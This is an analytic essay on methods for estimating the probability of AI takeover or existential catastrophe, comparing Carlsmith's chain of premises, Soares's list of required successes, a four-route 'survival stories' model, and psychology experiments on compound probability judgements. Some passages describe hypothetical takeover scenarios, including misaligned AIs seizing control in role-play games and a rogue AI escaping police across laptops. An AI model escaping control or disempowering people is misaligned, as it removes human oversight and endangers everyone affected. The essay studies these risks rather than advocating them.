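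*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimates the risk of AI takeover at five levels of effort and coordination, from 7% under Plan A, the most coordinated, to 75% in a world with almost no dedicated effort. Greenblatt later co-wrote the AI 2040 scenario with Kokotajlo, whose estimate for the best case is 15%. These figures suggest that the two may disagree about how safe the best case would be, although they do not define the plan and the outcome identically. On Greenblatt's figures, making the Plan A world ten percentage points more likely and the world with almost no dedicated effort ten points less likely would lower the overall risk by 6.8 points. Calculating the overall risk this way requires a risk estimate for each kind of world and a judgement about how likely each is, but no list of premises.

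### Whether the safe state would last

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the most likely way for Plan A to fail is for regulators to approve a dangerous AI they wrongly believe is safe, most probably in the early years. Each country would regulate its own companies, so Lifland's problem of many actors would recur among governments. Public research would help because other countries could see a mistake and object before it became a disaster. Kokotajlo's second worry is that the deal breaks down, for instance because of a war over Taiwan. The plan would then call for destroying the computing centres built since the deal, so that a new race would not start with far more computing power than the old one.

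His group has run about 100 role-playing exercises in which participants act as governments, companies and AIs. About ten began with the United States and China having informally agreed to something like Plan A, and these went much better on average. In roughly two of the games that went badly, governments restricted computing power without requiring openness about research. They made little progress on alignment over several years, then a new administration lifted the limits and misaligned AIs took over. These games can reveal ways for a plan to fail, but they are poor evidence of how often it would fail, because the person playing the AIs sometimes decides whether they are aligned.

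Three or four of the other games ended with a coordinated but incomplete slowdown. Most of the world's computing centres had shut down under an international agreement, but the United States, China, or both had a small secret project running on smuggled chips, and a rogue AI was moving between collections of laptops to escape the police. The games ran out of time before it was clear which side would win.

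One reader raised a related doubt in the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, arguing that limits on giant computing centres might not prevent extinction because researchers could discover and publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Others replied that the plan also slows research on algorithms, and that most algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing power. The first reader wanted governments to restrict publication and to keep Chinese officials and researchers constantly present in American laboratories, and American ones in Chinese laboratories. Another commenter pointed out that both governments would then know about any such method, and each could use it in secret.

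That reduces the number of actors to two, but the problem remains. If each government had an independent 1% chance per year of secretly breaking the agreement, the chance that at least one did so within 30 years would be 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%.

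## Whether a list of required successes makes survival look too unlikely

A chain of required successes also multiplies probabilities, so it can go wrong in the same three ways as Carlsmith's argument, except that the errors make survival, rather than catastrophe, look too unlikely. First, the successes may share a cause. In the earlier illustration with skilled and unskilled people, ignoring the shared cause lowers the estimated chance of completing all six steps from 27% to 4.7%. If humanity needed those six steps to survive, the estimated chance of catastrophe would rise from 73% to 95%. Second, forecasters may hesitate to give a success 95%, just as they hesitate to give a failure 95%. Third, people may survive by a route that the list leaves out. Soares made all three complaints about Carlsmith's argument, so it is fair to ask whether they also apply to his own.

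### Soares's reply to the charge

Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, raised the objection himself. He published the post on 27 July 2022 for people who thought he saw ruin as a small target. He believed that survival was the small target and that most possible outcomes were ruin. He put the chance of ruin from misaligned AGI within our lifetimes above 90%. The title calls ruin "disjunctive" because any one of many failures would be enough to cause it.

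Soares's list of what has to go right has sixteen main items in three groups. The state of the world must allow someone to use AGI to make things good, so a leading organisation must have enough time and governments must not get in its way. Researchers must solve the technical problem of alignment and see every lethal difficulty early enough to deal with it. The organisation that builds the system must be run well enough to tell a real solution from a fake one. Soares called this a toy model, and he did not assign probabilities to the items or multiply them.

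He then imagined a reader accusing him of "the dual fallacy", because he seemed to be multiplying three fairly low probabilities that were probably correlated. He agreed that they were correlated, especially because "the world is derpy", meaning that humanity is generally incompetent. His main evidence was the American government's response to COVID-19, which he said included banning private testing, confiscating protective equipment that states had bought, and warning citizens not to use such equipment. He also complained that only a tiny part of the AI field worked on alignment, and that most of this work did not try to engage with the problems he considered lethal.

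Soares acknowledged that the correlation is partly good news. People who can solve one of these problems are more likely to be able to solve the others, so the chance of survival is greater than the product of the separate chances. He wrote that no matter how many problems he listed, his estimate of survival could not fall below the probability that he was wrong about humanity's future competence.

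But he thought that probability was small, and he did not expect a shock to raise it much, because a world that has had a shock tends to end up "in some even stranger state". After the 2012 American election, for example, he had been cautiously hopeful that political pressure would improve both parties, but the 2016 election was not what he had hoped for. He said his whole argument could fail if people soon started handling AGI far better than they seem to handle other problems. He also allowed some chance that his model was badly wrong, and a "teeny" chance that people would get past every obstacle anyway.

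This is a good answer to the charge of ignoring a common cause. For example, if humanity has a 10% chance of becoming competent enough to meet all the requirements, and almost no chance of survival otherwise, its chance of survival is close to 10% whether the list has three items or thirty. The minimum is a little lower than Soares said, because competent people can still fail. If they would succeed 70% of the time, the minimum is 7%.

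The answer also makes the list less important. If a single judgement about competence determines the estimate, the sixteen items mostly explain why competence would be needed in so many places. A reader who thinks humanity has an even chance of handling the problem competently can accept every item and still reject Soares's 90%.

### Requirements that can replace each other

Soares conceded that some of his items trade off against each other. With a good enough technical solution, the developers might not need to be well organised, or the world might not need to coordinate. He did not say how much difference this makes, but it can be large.

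Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance of a robust alignment method that even a careless organisation could use, a 40% chance of a fragile one that needs careful handling, and a 40% chance of none. Suppose also that the organisation has a 30% chance of being careful, whichever method exists. If survival requires both a method and a careful organisation, the chance of survival is 0.60 × 0.30 = 18%. If the robust method is enough even when the organisation is careless, the chance is 0.20 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 32%.

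The substitution works less well in the other direction. A careful organisation with no alignment method can only decline to build the system and hope that everyone else declines too.

Soares also said that people might survive by a route outside his list, developing whole brain emulation before AGI and so avoiding the alignment problem, at least in its usual form. He said this possibility sets a minimum for the chance of survival, however long the list of requirements. But he was pessimistic enough about the alternatives he knew of that his overall estimate of ruin stayed above 90%.

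In his review of Carlsmith, Soares gave a 15% chance that the technology would not arrive by 2070, which alone limits the chance of catastrophe by then to 85%. His later estimate put ruin above 90% "in our lifetimes", so he must have come to expect AGI sooner or have been thinking of lifetimes that extend well beyond 2070.

A commenter on the post found another gap in the list, which assumes without stating it that an early rogue AI would certainly defeat humanity. The commenter thought this assumption quite likely to be false. Another commenter defended it by arguing that human intelligence is easy to surpass, since evolution did not select people for scientific ability and they can't multiply two eight-digit numbers in their heads in under a second. This commenter added that only about a year passed between the first time an AI beat a professional at the board game Go and the last time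 a professional beat one of the best AIs.

These comparisons support the claim that AI can become far more capable than people. They are weaker evidence about the *first* system that turns against people, which may be only slightly more capable, or more capable in only some of the ways that matter. The second commenter defended a weaker claim, that at least one system built within about five years of the first AGI could win. If that is right, surviving the first attempt would only give people more time, and the argument would again depend on whether they are competent enough to use it well.

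### Stating a requirement and arguing for it

In the discussion of *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (Sempere, 2023), Nuño Sempere, a member of Lifland's forecasting group Samotsvety, wrote that the list was probably a good statement of what Soares thought needed to happen, but that Soares had not argued for it. Readers could only ask themselves whether each requirement seemed plausible, and whether it seemed plausible that all of them were needed.

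Sempere's example was the requirement that no government flail about in a way that stops someone from saving the world. Soares cited the response to COVID-19 as evidence, but Sempere expected the Department of Defense to handle a threat from AGI. He considered it much more competent, and thought it could take measures such as blocking exports of chipmaking equipment to China. This is a fair challenge to the evidence for a single common cause, because if competence varies a lot between parts of a government, failure in a pandemic is a weaker sign of failure with AI.

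Sempere was also uneasy about how readily people around him had accepted Soares's criticism of Carlsmith. When a multi-step argument produces a low estimate, he wrote, the method may be biased, or the outcome may require several things to happen. He thought people should give some probability to both explanations, and he leaned towards thinking that catastrophe depends more on several things all happening than on any one of several things happening.

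His complaint also applies to a list of failures, but Carlsmith defends his premises over many pages of his report. Soares wrote his post to explain a view that people had misunderstood, so he understandably argued for less of it. His list can correct that misunderstanding, but it doesn't give a sceptic much reason to adopt his view.

### When many possible failures look like certain failure

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum describes "a kind of reverse multiple-stage fallacy". Someone who wants an event to look likely can divide it into many mutually exclusive ways of happening, slightly overestimate the probability of each, and add them up. For illustration, ten such routes to a catastrophe total 30% if each has a 3% chance, but 60% if each has a 6% chance. The post's author had rarely seen anyone do this sum explicitly. More often, people say that the case for something is disjunctive,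 and the overestimate stays implicit.

The error is easier to miss in a chain of successes. Suppose someone gives each of Soares's sixteen items a 20% chance of going wrong. Adding these gives 320%, an impossible total that would alert anyone to the overlap between the failures. Multiplying sixteen successes at 80% gives a 2.8% chance of survival, which looks like a plausible pessimistic estimate. At 95% each, the chance of survival is 44%, and an even chance requires about 96% each. A forecaster who is reluctant to go above 80% for any uncertain claim will therefore end up almost certain of ruin.

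In the dialogue *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a character called Simplicia makes this accusation against Doomimir, a pessimist. Doomimir thinks two dozen things might change as AIs go from being weaker than humans, when people can still correct them, to being stronger. He argues that even if people foresee three-quarters of these changes, some of their solutions will fail on the first try, and they will have no solutions for the changes they didn't foresee. Simplicia asks why this is a fair way to divide up the problem.

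She compares it to a mistaken argument that nobody could build an AI that makes pictures people enjoy. Such a system has to get hands, birds, composition and pleasing colour combinations right, and solving so many separate problems at once might seem hopeless. But image generators exist, and the problems were not independent, because the same general ability to learn from examples helped with all of them.

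One reader replied that developers did not solve image generation on the first attempt. Early systems produced crazy pictures, and developers could improve them gradually because a bad picture does little harm. The example therefore shows that a long list of difficulties can have a common solution, but not that people would find it without failing first. Doomimir's argument depends on the difficulty of succeeding without earlier failures at least as much as on the number of changes.

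Another reader illustrated the common cause with a jar of jelly beans that are either all red, all green or all blue. The chance of drawing 100 blue beans in a row is one in three, since after the first blue bean the rest are certain. Someone who treated the draws as independent would multiply one third by itself 100 times and get about 2 in 10⁴⁸. The reader thought that treating linked events as independent was a bigger problem than reluctance to give extreme probabilities.

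The reader who joked about a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy" warned that past success does not always make future success more likely. If a team notices and fixes three problems in a row, this is evidence that it repairs problems after they appear, and it should make us *less* confident that the team will prevent a fourth. A team that had prevented the first three would deserve more confidence. A forecaster who conditions on earlier successes therefore has to know what kind of successes they were. For AI, the difference matters a great deal if the last problem can't be repaired afterwards.

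Simplicia's criticism does not show that survival is likely. Lewis had already observed that neither layout is clearly safer. Even if survival had only one real requirement, and someone had badly divided it into twenty-four, that requirement could be difficult enough to make the world as dangerous as Soares believed.

### Four routes, any one of which is enough

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, a paper that the journal *Philosophy of AI* published in 2025, also ask how humanity might survive, but they don't list things that must all go right. They start from two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either is false, and the three philosophers distinguish two ways for each to fail:

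- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Extremely powerful systems have goals that give them no reason to destroy humanity.
- Some of them do have such a reason, but people can reliably detect and disable them.

They compare these routes to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and a disaster happens only if it passes through a hole in every one. To estimate the chance of destruction, they multiply the probability that each route fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. The paper covers the next few thousand years. It counts extinction, near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as destruction, but not the loss of political control alone. Its results are therefore not directly comparable with Carlsmith's. The table gives its main examples.

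| Imagined forecaster | Scientific barriers | Ban | Harmless goals | Detection and disabling | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| "Alignment fan" | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

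The arithmetic is the same as in Carlsmith's positive versions, where one piece of good luck is enough. Soares thought that layout made survival look too likely, but the pessimist in the table uses it and still expects destruction. Cappelen and colleagues argue that each route has its own serious difficulties, and conclude that the risk is at least about 5%. For example, someone who gives the first two routes together an 80% chance must give the other two together more than a 75% chance to keep the risk below 5%, because 0.20 × 0.25 is 5%.

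Their layout also affects the numbers. The moderate optimist's 6.25% is one half to the fourth power. Adding a fifth route with a 50% chance would reduce it to 3.1%, below the 5% that the paper calls significant, even though nothing about AI would have changed. Soares found the same drift towards the coin-toss answer in Carlsmith's report.

The paper's structure includes routes to survival that a simple chain of successes leaves out. Soares wrote that his list assumes people face a real alignment problem under some time pressure. It therefore applies mainly to worlds where neither scientific barriers nor a ban has stopped AI. The "alignment fan" forecaster gives those two routes a combined 28% chance (1 − 0.90 × 0.80), and so could think all sixteen of Soares's items were hopeless and still give humanity a 28% chance of survival. An overall estimate based on the list has to add the chance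 of never needing it.

But each route has several requirements. According to Cappelen and colleagues, a ban needs decision-makers to believe that AI is extremely dangerous, to judge that the danger outweighs the benefits, and to coordinate well enough to stop a race. Survival therefore requires only one route to succeed, but a route succeeds only if all its requirements are met.

An invented example shows how the two combine. Suppose scientific barriers have a 10% chance of working. A ban has three conditions, each with a 60% chance given the ones before, so its overall chance is 21.6%. Alignment has a 22.5% chance, which is Soares's sample figure. Detecting and disabling dangerous systems each have a 50% chance, so the chance of doing both is 25%. If each route's figure assumes that the earlier routes have failed, the chance that all four fail is 0.90 × 0.784 × 0.775 × 0.75, or about 41%.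 Humanity then has about a 59% chance of survival, although no single route has more than a 25% chance.

This total would be too high if the figures did not account for what the routes have in common. A civilisation that can't agree on a ban may also be bad at supervising AI. Cappelen and colleagues note that some of the difficulties they raise for alignment also apply to oversight, and that conflict between AIs and humans would make both harder.

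They also describe a case where success on one route prevents success on another. In 2030, a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because there was no disaster, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a more powerful system gets past the technology and destroys humanity. A serious accident might have saved everyone by frightening governments into a ban. The case shows that one success can make another less likely, though they do not conclude that people should let accidents happen.

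### Routes that nobody listed

In *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, Dung (2025) praised this method but objected that a list of routes to survival may be incomplete, which would make destruction look too likely. He treated the method's result as an upper limit on the risk and the result of a traditional argument like Carlsmith's as a lower limit, and recommended using both. If the lower limit were above the upper one, at least one of the estimates would be wrong.

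His main example was a world with many superhuman AIs, perhaps all misaligned and outside human control, in which none can destroy humanity because the others would stop it. He compared this to how no single person has ever been able to cause an existential catastrophe, and how large groups who might want one would struggle to coordinate. Such a world would also be an exception to Lifland's requirement that no developer ever deploys a disastrous system. Lifland's calculation treats each additional developer as another chance of failure, but in this world the additional systems restrain each other.

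Dung argued that adding an item for "all other ways to survive" makes the list logically complete but does not improve the estimate, because nobody can judge the probability of a category without some idea of what is in it. An unconsidered scenario also makes the estimate too low if it technically belongs to a route already on the list, because the forecaster did not have it in mind when choosing that route's probability. Soares faces the same difficulty, since he expected any hope of survival to come mostly from surprises he had not thought of.

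Replying to their critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accepted that their method gives an upper limit on the risk and were willing to add a world of many AIs as a fifth route. But they did not think they had overestimated the risk by much. They compared their method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing reasons the friend might not, such as illness, a better party or a babysitter who cancels. The list may be incomplete, but it would be strange if the friend stayed away for a reason that wasn't on it.

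The comparison makes the method look better than it is. People know why guests miss parties because they have seen it happen many times, but nobody has yet seen a civilisation survive, or fail to survive, extremely powerful AI. The paper's first version also treated a world of many AIs only as an extreme case of oversight, and a single commentary was enough to make it a separate route.

The fifth route may not help much, however. If AIs bargain with each other, the aligned ones might secure a share of the world's resources for humanity, which would be better than relying entirely on a single system. But Cappelen and colleagues point out that the AIs might fight instead, that destroying humanity might be easy even with aligned AIs defending it, and that aligned systems might be weaker because safety reduces their capabilities.

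### What a chain of successes has to show

The four-route paper is compatible with the idea that survival has requirements, but by its standard a condition is necessary only if every route to survival depends on it. A reader can check one of Soares's items by imagining a world where only that item is missing and everything else on the list has gone right, then estimating the chance of survival there. In the formula with r, s₁ and s₀, this tests whether s₀ is close to zero.

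Some of the sixteen items would probably fail this check. For example, Soares wants the leading developers not to leak their insights because a larger lead might give them three years to work out alignment instead of six months. If they got enough time another way, such as through an agreement between governments, a leak would do much less harm. Preventing leaks is one way to meet the requirement for time, so anyone who multiplies the probabilities of both is counting the same difficulty twice. Where two items can replace each other, the chain should contain a single requirement that either can meet.

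Even a complete failure of alignment is not necessarily fatal. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc observes that countries have conflicting goals and want power, yet do not inevitably destroy one another. Cappelen and colleagues answer that peace between countries depends partly on deterrence, which may not work against AIs vastly more powerful than people. Anyone who multiplies the probabilities of required successes first has to show that survival strictly requires alignment.

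Each probability must also be conditional on the other successes. Soares rightly applies this when he leaves out deliberate misuse of aligned AI, because he would feel fairly optimistic that the people in charge would behave reasonably if humanity had achieved everything on his list. The same reasoning should raise many of the probabilities on the list itself. If governments have not interfered, a leading organisation has years to spare, and researchers have foreseen every lethal problem, then the organisation's staff very probably care about alignment. A forecaster who still gives that item 80% has not taken the other successes into account.

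If a chain passes both checks, its product is an upper bound on the chance of survival, and a list of alternative routes gives a lower bound. Comparing the two is a version of the test Dung proposed. The three requirements in Soares's 2021 example allow at most a 22.5% chance of surviving to 2070, while the "alignment fan" gives humanity at least a 78% chance of surviving AI for thousands of years. These estimates can't both be right, and the people who hold them would have to find out whether they disagree about a probability or about whether one of the requirements is necessary.

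## What experiments show about judging events in steps

Soares thinks that people who want to look uncertain set the probability of each step too close to 50%. Carlsmith thinks that people who judge a vivid story as a whole can overlook how many separate things have to happen. Both can be right, because people make different mistakes when they judge an outcome all at once than when they estimate the probability of each step and multiply.

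### Judging the whole outcome at once

Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, had people choose between bets on a single chance event and bets on a series of them. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, describe three of the bets:

- drawing a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles are red (a 50% chance)
- drawing red seven times in a row from a bag in which 90% are red, putting the marble back each time (48%)
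- drawing red at least once in seven tries from a bag in which 10% are red (52%)

Most people preferred seven reds in a row to the single draw, and the single draw to the bet on at least one red. They chose the less likely event both times. Tversky and Kahneman explain this by anchoring, the habit of starting from a number at hand and adjusting it too little. People who start from the 90% chance of drawing one red marble don't lower it enough for seven in a row, and people who start from 10% don't raise it enough for at least one red.

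The bets show the direction of the error better than its size, since people need to misjudge the odds by only a couple of points to make these choices. Errors in mental arithmetic can be much larger. In one experiment, high school students had five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers 1 through 8, which is 40,320. The median estimate was 512 among students who saw the numbers in ascending order and 2,250 among those who saw them in descending order.

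Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people will be too optimistic about plans, which need every stage to succeed, and will underestimate the risk of failure in a complex system such as a nuclear reactor, which can break down in many ways. Each side in the AI dispute can use these conclusions. People who judge catastrophe as a whole will tend to overrate its probability if it needs six things to happen, and multiplying the probabilities of the steps, as Carlsmith does, is a remedy. But if survival needs several things to go right, they will overrate survival instead, as Soares believes. The experiments don't show which description of AI is correct.

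The experiments do support Lifland's complaint that people struggle to account for the number of developers. A reader who starts from one developer's 5% risk and adjusts too little will estimate a total far below 64%, the combined risk from 20 independent developers at 5% each.

The people in these bets also knew how many marbles were red, so multiplying would have given them the exact answer. Nobody knows the corresponding probabilities for AI, so Carlsmith and his reviewers had to judge the probability of each step before multiplying.

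### Missing branches and named parts

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied how people judge causes when the list they are given is incomplete. They showed people a diagram of reasons a car might not start, with main branches such as the battery, the ignition and the fuel system, and a last branch for all other problems. Some people saw the whole diagram and estimated how many of 100 failures belonged to each branch. Others saw a version with three of the main branches missing.

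The failures from the missing branches should all have moved to "all other problems". According to a review by Fox, Bardolet and Lieb (2005), in *Experimental Business Research*, that category did grow, but by less than the missing branches' share. Both students and experienced mechanics spread the rest over the branches they could still see.

This result supports the worry about omitted routes. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes outside his premises, but that is an estimate for a category like "all other problems", and people tend to make such estimates too low. The result also applies to lists of ways to survive, so it supports Dung's objection that Cappelen and colleagues may have left some of those ways out.

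In a related finding, Tversky and Koehler (1994) showed in *Support Theory* that an event seems more probable when its description names particular ways it could happen, and less probable when the description of the alternative names ways the alternative could happen. For example, people asked how likely a friend is to miss a party should give a higher answer if the question mentions illness, a better party and an unreliable babysitter. When people judge the probability of each possibility separately, their estimates tend to add up to more than the estimate for the event as a whole. The effect is weaker when people estimate how often something happens instead of how probable it is.

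Support theory applies more directly to lists in which any one item is enough. Illness alone is enough to keep the friend at home, but Carlsmith's catastrophe needs all six premises, so the theory doesn't show that splitting catastrophe into those premises makes it look more likely, which would contradict Soares. Soares's catalogue of things that could ruin humanity may make ruin seem more likely than it is, and Carlsmith's positive versions, which list ways to avoid catastrophe, may do the same for safety.

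Tversky and Koehler also found that when there are only two possibilities, people's probabilities for them add up to about 100%. Asking about survival instead of catastrophe should therefore make little difference by itself. Which of the two the question describes in detail matters more.

Describing an event in more detail does not always make people judge it more likely, as a later experiment by Craig Fox and Robert Clemen showed. They asked people how likely it was that a school other than Wharton would come top of the next *Business Week* ranking of business schools. Naming Chicago, Harvard, Kellogg and Stanford within that question did not raise people's answers. The total was significantly higher when each school had its own line and people judged it separately.

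### The pull towards equal shares

In five studies reported in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, Fox and Clemen (2005) found that people's probabilities are biased towards equal shares among the options the questioner lists, which they call partition dependence. They think people start by treating the options as equally likely and then adjust too little for what they know, so the same event gets a higher probability when the list splits it into more options.

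The table shows median answers that Fox, Bardolet and Lieb report from an earlier draft of this work. In each group, half the people judged the event as a single option and half judged it in several parts, whose probabilities the researchers added.

| Who judged what | As one option | As several options | What equal shares would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision analysts: their professional society will have more than 1,000 members in five years. | 12% | 27% | 20% and 80% |
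| MBA students: the NASDAQ share index will end the year at 4,000 or below. | 25% | 50% | 25% and 75% |
| MBA students: the Jakarta share index will end the year at 4,000 or below. | 25% | 75% | 25% and 75% |

The students knew something about the NASDAQ but almost nothing about the Jakarta index, and their median answers for the Jakarta index matched equal shares exactly. The layout also more than doubled the decision analysts' answer, even though they study this kind of judgement professionally.

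Partition dependence is the closest effect psychologists have studied to Soares's claim that people drift towards 1 in 2ⁿ. A premise has two options, true or false, so an equal share is 50%. Partition dependence therefore predicts that people will misjudge even a single step, drifting towards 50%. Bar-Hillel's bets concern how people *combine* probabilities they already know, while the fault trees and support theory concern alternative ways for one thing to happen.

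Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich tested the pull towards 50% by changing only the wording of a question. They asked University of Chicago students how likely Sunday was to be hotter than any other day of the next week, which suggests a yes or no answer, and the median estimate was 30%. When they asked how likely the week's highest temperature was to fall on Sunday, which brings seven days to mind, the median was 15%.

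In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated the experiment with 603 Americans recruited online. Their medians for the weather question were 24% and 15%. They also asked about a job applicant after showing people part of a recommendation letter, and the yes-or-no wording raised the median from 50% to 70%. But most effects were smaller than in the original experiment. Wording made no reliable difference to answers about a company in the Dow Jones index, or to how many people chose an uncertain larger payment over a certain smaller one.

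Depending on the question, only 5% to 20% of people who saw the yes-or-no wording gave an answer within five points of 50%. Soares's coin-toss figures are therefore an extreme case of a tendency that is usually much milder.

In another experiment that Tversky and Kahneman report, people read a personality sketch of a man called Dick that contained nothing to suggest whether he was an engineer or a lawyer. They put the chance that he was an engineer at 50%, whether the researchers had told them that 70% of the group he came from were engineers or only 30%. Without the sketch, people used the 70% or 30% figure correctly. A page of inconclusive discussion about a premise might similarly move a forecaster's estimate away from a better-founded figure.

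The other result concerned 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking. One group named values that they thought had a 90% chance of being too high, or too low. A second group judged the odds for those same values, and their median answer was 3 to 1, or 75%. If someone lowered their estimate from 90% to 75% at each of six steps, the product would fall from 53% to 18%.

But the second group's caution improved their accuracy. Events that the first group put at 10% happened 24% of the time, while events that the second group put at 34% on average happened 26% of the time. A pull towards 50% can partly correct overconfidence, so resisting it improves an estimate only if the more extreme figure was right.

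The effect on a product also depends on whether the steps' probabilities are above or below 50%. Suppose each figure people report is a weighted average, with 90% of the weight on their considered judgement and 10% on 50%. Someone who thinks a step has a 95% chance will then report 90.5%. Over sixteen such steps, the product falls from 44% to 20%.

Undoing the same pull raises Carlsmith's total only from 5.1% to 5.6%. His 65% figures rise to about 67%, his 80% to 83% and his 95% to 100%, but his two 40% figures fall to about 39%. The pull can't be stronger than 10% on this assumption, because correcting for it would push the probability of his last premise above 100%. The same correction raises Soares's sample estimate of survival from 22.5% to about 24%.

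A pull towards 50% also can't explain why Carlsmith's two lowest figures are below 50%, because it can't turn a considered judgement of 90% into a reported 40%.

### Taking earlier steps into account

Tversky and Kahneman describe some evidence relevant to Yudkowsky's suspicion that people update too little when they imagine earlier steps coming true. In one problem, an urn holds red and white balls, two-thirds of one colour and one-third of the other. If you draw 20 balls and get 12 red and 8 white, the odds that the urn is mostly red are 16 to 1, assuming mostly red and mostly white were equally likely at the start. In problems like this, people give odds far less extreme than the correct ones, a tendency psychologists call conservatism.

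Fox and Levav's findings in *Partition–Edit–Count* suggest that people typically judge conditional probabilities by listing the possibilities, crossing out those that the condition rules out, and treating the rest as equally likely. This works for dice and cards, but it can give badly wrong answers when the condition makes a possibility less likely without excluding it.

The earlier illustration with skilled and unskilled people is an example of this. A successful first step doesn't rule out that the people are unskilled. Someone who only rules out impossible cases would therefore keep the chance of skill at 50%, give every step a 60% chance, and reach 4.7% instead of the correct 27%. They could still sincerely say that every figure was conditional on the earlier steps.

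People can overreact to information too. In the experiments with engineers and lawyers, people who read a personality sketch mostly ignored how many engineers were in the group, even though that should have greatly affected their answers. A forecaster who pictures an AI disaster in detail might likewise give too much weight to how well it fits a story about losing control. So the experiments give Yudkowsky's claim some support, but they don't show that people always update too little.

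### Whether splitting a question improves the answer

A few studies compare direct judgements with judgements built up from parts. In *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, graduate business students answered 32 general knowledge questions in two experiments. Combining conditional probabilities gave more accurate and more consistent answers than direct judgement, apparently because the calculation reduced random errors. This is good evidence for splitting questions, but not for splitting them into a long chain. The method conditions on a related event, so it is closer to the formula with r, s₁ and s₀ than to multiplying the probabilities of six premises.

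Research on estimating quantities gives mixed results. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong reanalysed two earlier studies in which people estimated a number by multiplying its parts. Splitting the estimate improved accuracy on nine problems whose answers were extreme and very uncertain, but not on six others. Existential catastrophe is also uncertain, but the problems concerned quantities, not the probability of a single event.

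MacGregor, in *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, warns that multiplication is especially sensitive to correlated errors. Suppose six steps each have an 80% chance, so the correct product is 26%. If a forecaster puts three of them five points too high and three five points too low, the errors almost cancel, and the answer is still 26%. If all six are five points too low, the answer is 18%. A reluctance to give high probabilities produces this more damaging kind of error, because it pushes the estimates for likely steps down together.

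Forecasting researchers disagree about how much the method helps. *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak* quotes at length from a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues. The review cites a study in which several special events had disturbed the data at once, and forecasters did better when they estimated each event's effect separately. But the reviewers also wrote that many proposals for splitting up judgements rest on "an act of faith" that doing so must improve accuracy.

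Recent work gives little reason to expect that telling an AI forecaster to split a question will help much. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) compared many sets of instructions, including ones to break an event into parts or to estimate it from rough component figures. Most made little difference to accuracy, and some reduced it. Current models are considerably more capable and may make better use of such instructions.

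Forecasters can also split a question without multiplying the answers. In a procedure from *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), one AI agent writes up to five smaller questions. Other agents forecast the answers without knowing the main question, and their forecasts inform a final judgement about it. Because they don't know the main question, these agents can't adjust their forecasts to favour a particular final answer. The final forecast can also allow for ways the event could happen that the smaller questions omit. But the final forecaster may still combine the answers badly, which is the problem that multiplication is meant to solve.

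### From marbles and share prices to advanced AI

Expertise doesn't remove these biases. The mechanics had practical experience, the decision analysts had professional knowledge of probability, and Tversky and Kahneman found similar errors in trained researchers who judged intuitively. So it is reasonable to expect the same kinds of error from Carlsmith's reviewers.

The size of the errors is much harder to predict. In the table, splitting the event moved the Jakarta answers by the full 50 points that equal shares would imply, and the NASDAQ answers by half of that. It moved the decision analysts' answers by 15 points out of a possible 60. Knowledge helps, but it isn't clear what counts as knowledge of advanced AI. Carlsmith had thought about his premises far more carefully than the students had about Jakarta, but he had no past cases to learn from.

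People also can't learn to judge an event like this one from repeated feedback. Tversky and Kahneman point out that people could check their probabilities by counting how often the events they call 90% likely happen, though few do. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report have a strong record by this measure, but it comes from other kinds of events.

Researchers could test Soares's complaint more directly by giving Carlsmith's premises to a random half of a group of AI experts and a list of requirements for survival to the other half. If the first group's probability of catastrophe and the second group's probability of survival added up to much less than 100%, the layout would probably be affecting their answers. Unlike an experiment with marbles, the test couldn't show which group was closer to the truth.

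## How reviewers and forecasters chose their numbers

Carlsmith's reviewers all estimated the probability of steps towards catastrophe, so we can't tell from their answers what they would have said about a list of requirements for survival. Even though they all used the same layout, their totals ranged from 0.00002%, or 1 in 5 million, to above 77%.

Carlsmith published the figures in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. The table lists each named reviewer's probabilities in the order of the premises: timelines, incentives, alignment difficulty, high-impact failures, disempowerment and catastrophe. The third column gives their product, and the last gives the overall probability the reviewer stated.

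| Reviewer | Probabilities, in order (%) | Product | Stated overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75, 20, 0.1, 30, 0.5, 98 | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |
| Garfinkel | 30, 80, 15, 50, 30, 75 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25, 80, 40, 65, 20, 50 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Wallace | 10, 80, 30, 95, 75, no figure | 1.7% | 2% |
| Tarsney | 55, 80, 50, 40, 50, 80 | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Carlsmith | 65, 80, 40, 65, 40, 95 | 5.1% | 5% |
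| Nanda | 65, 50, 70, 63, 64, 98 | 9% | 9% |
| Levinstein | 75, 65, 65, 80, 50, 90 | 11% | 12% |
| Lifland | 65, 90, 75, 90, 80, 95 | 30% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 77, 90, 75, 90, 95, 98 | 44% | 65% |
| Soares | 85, 95, 95 (three premises) | 77% | Above 77% |

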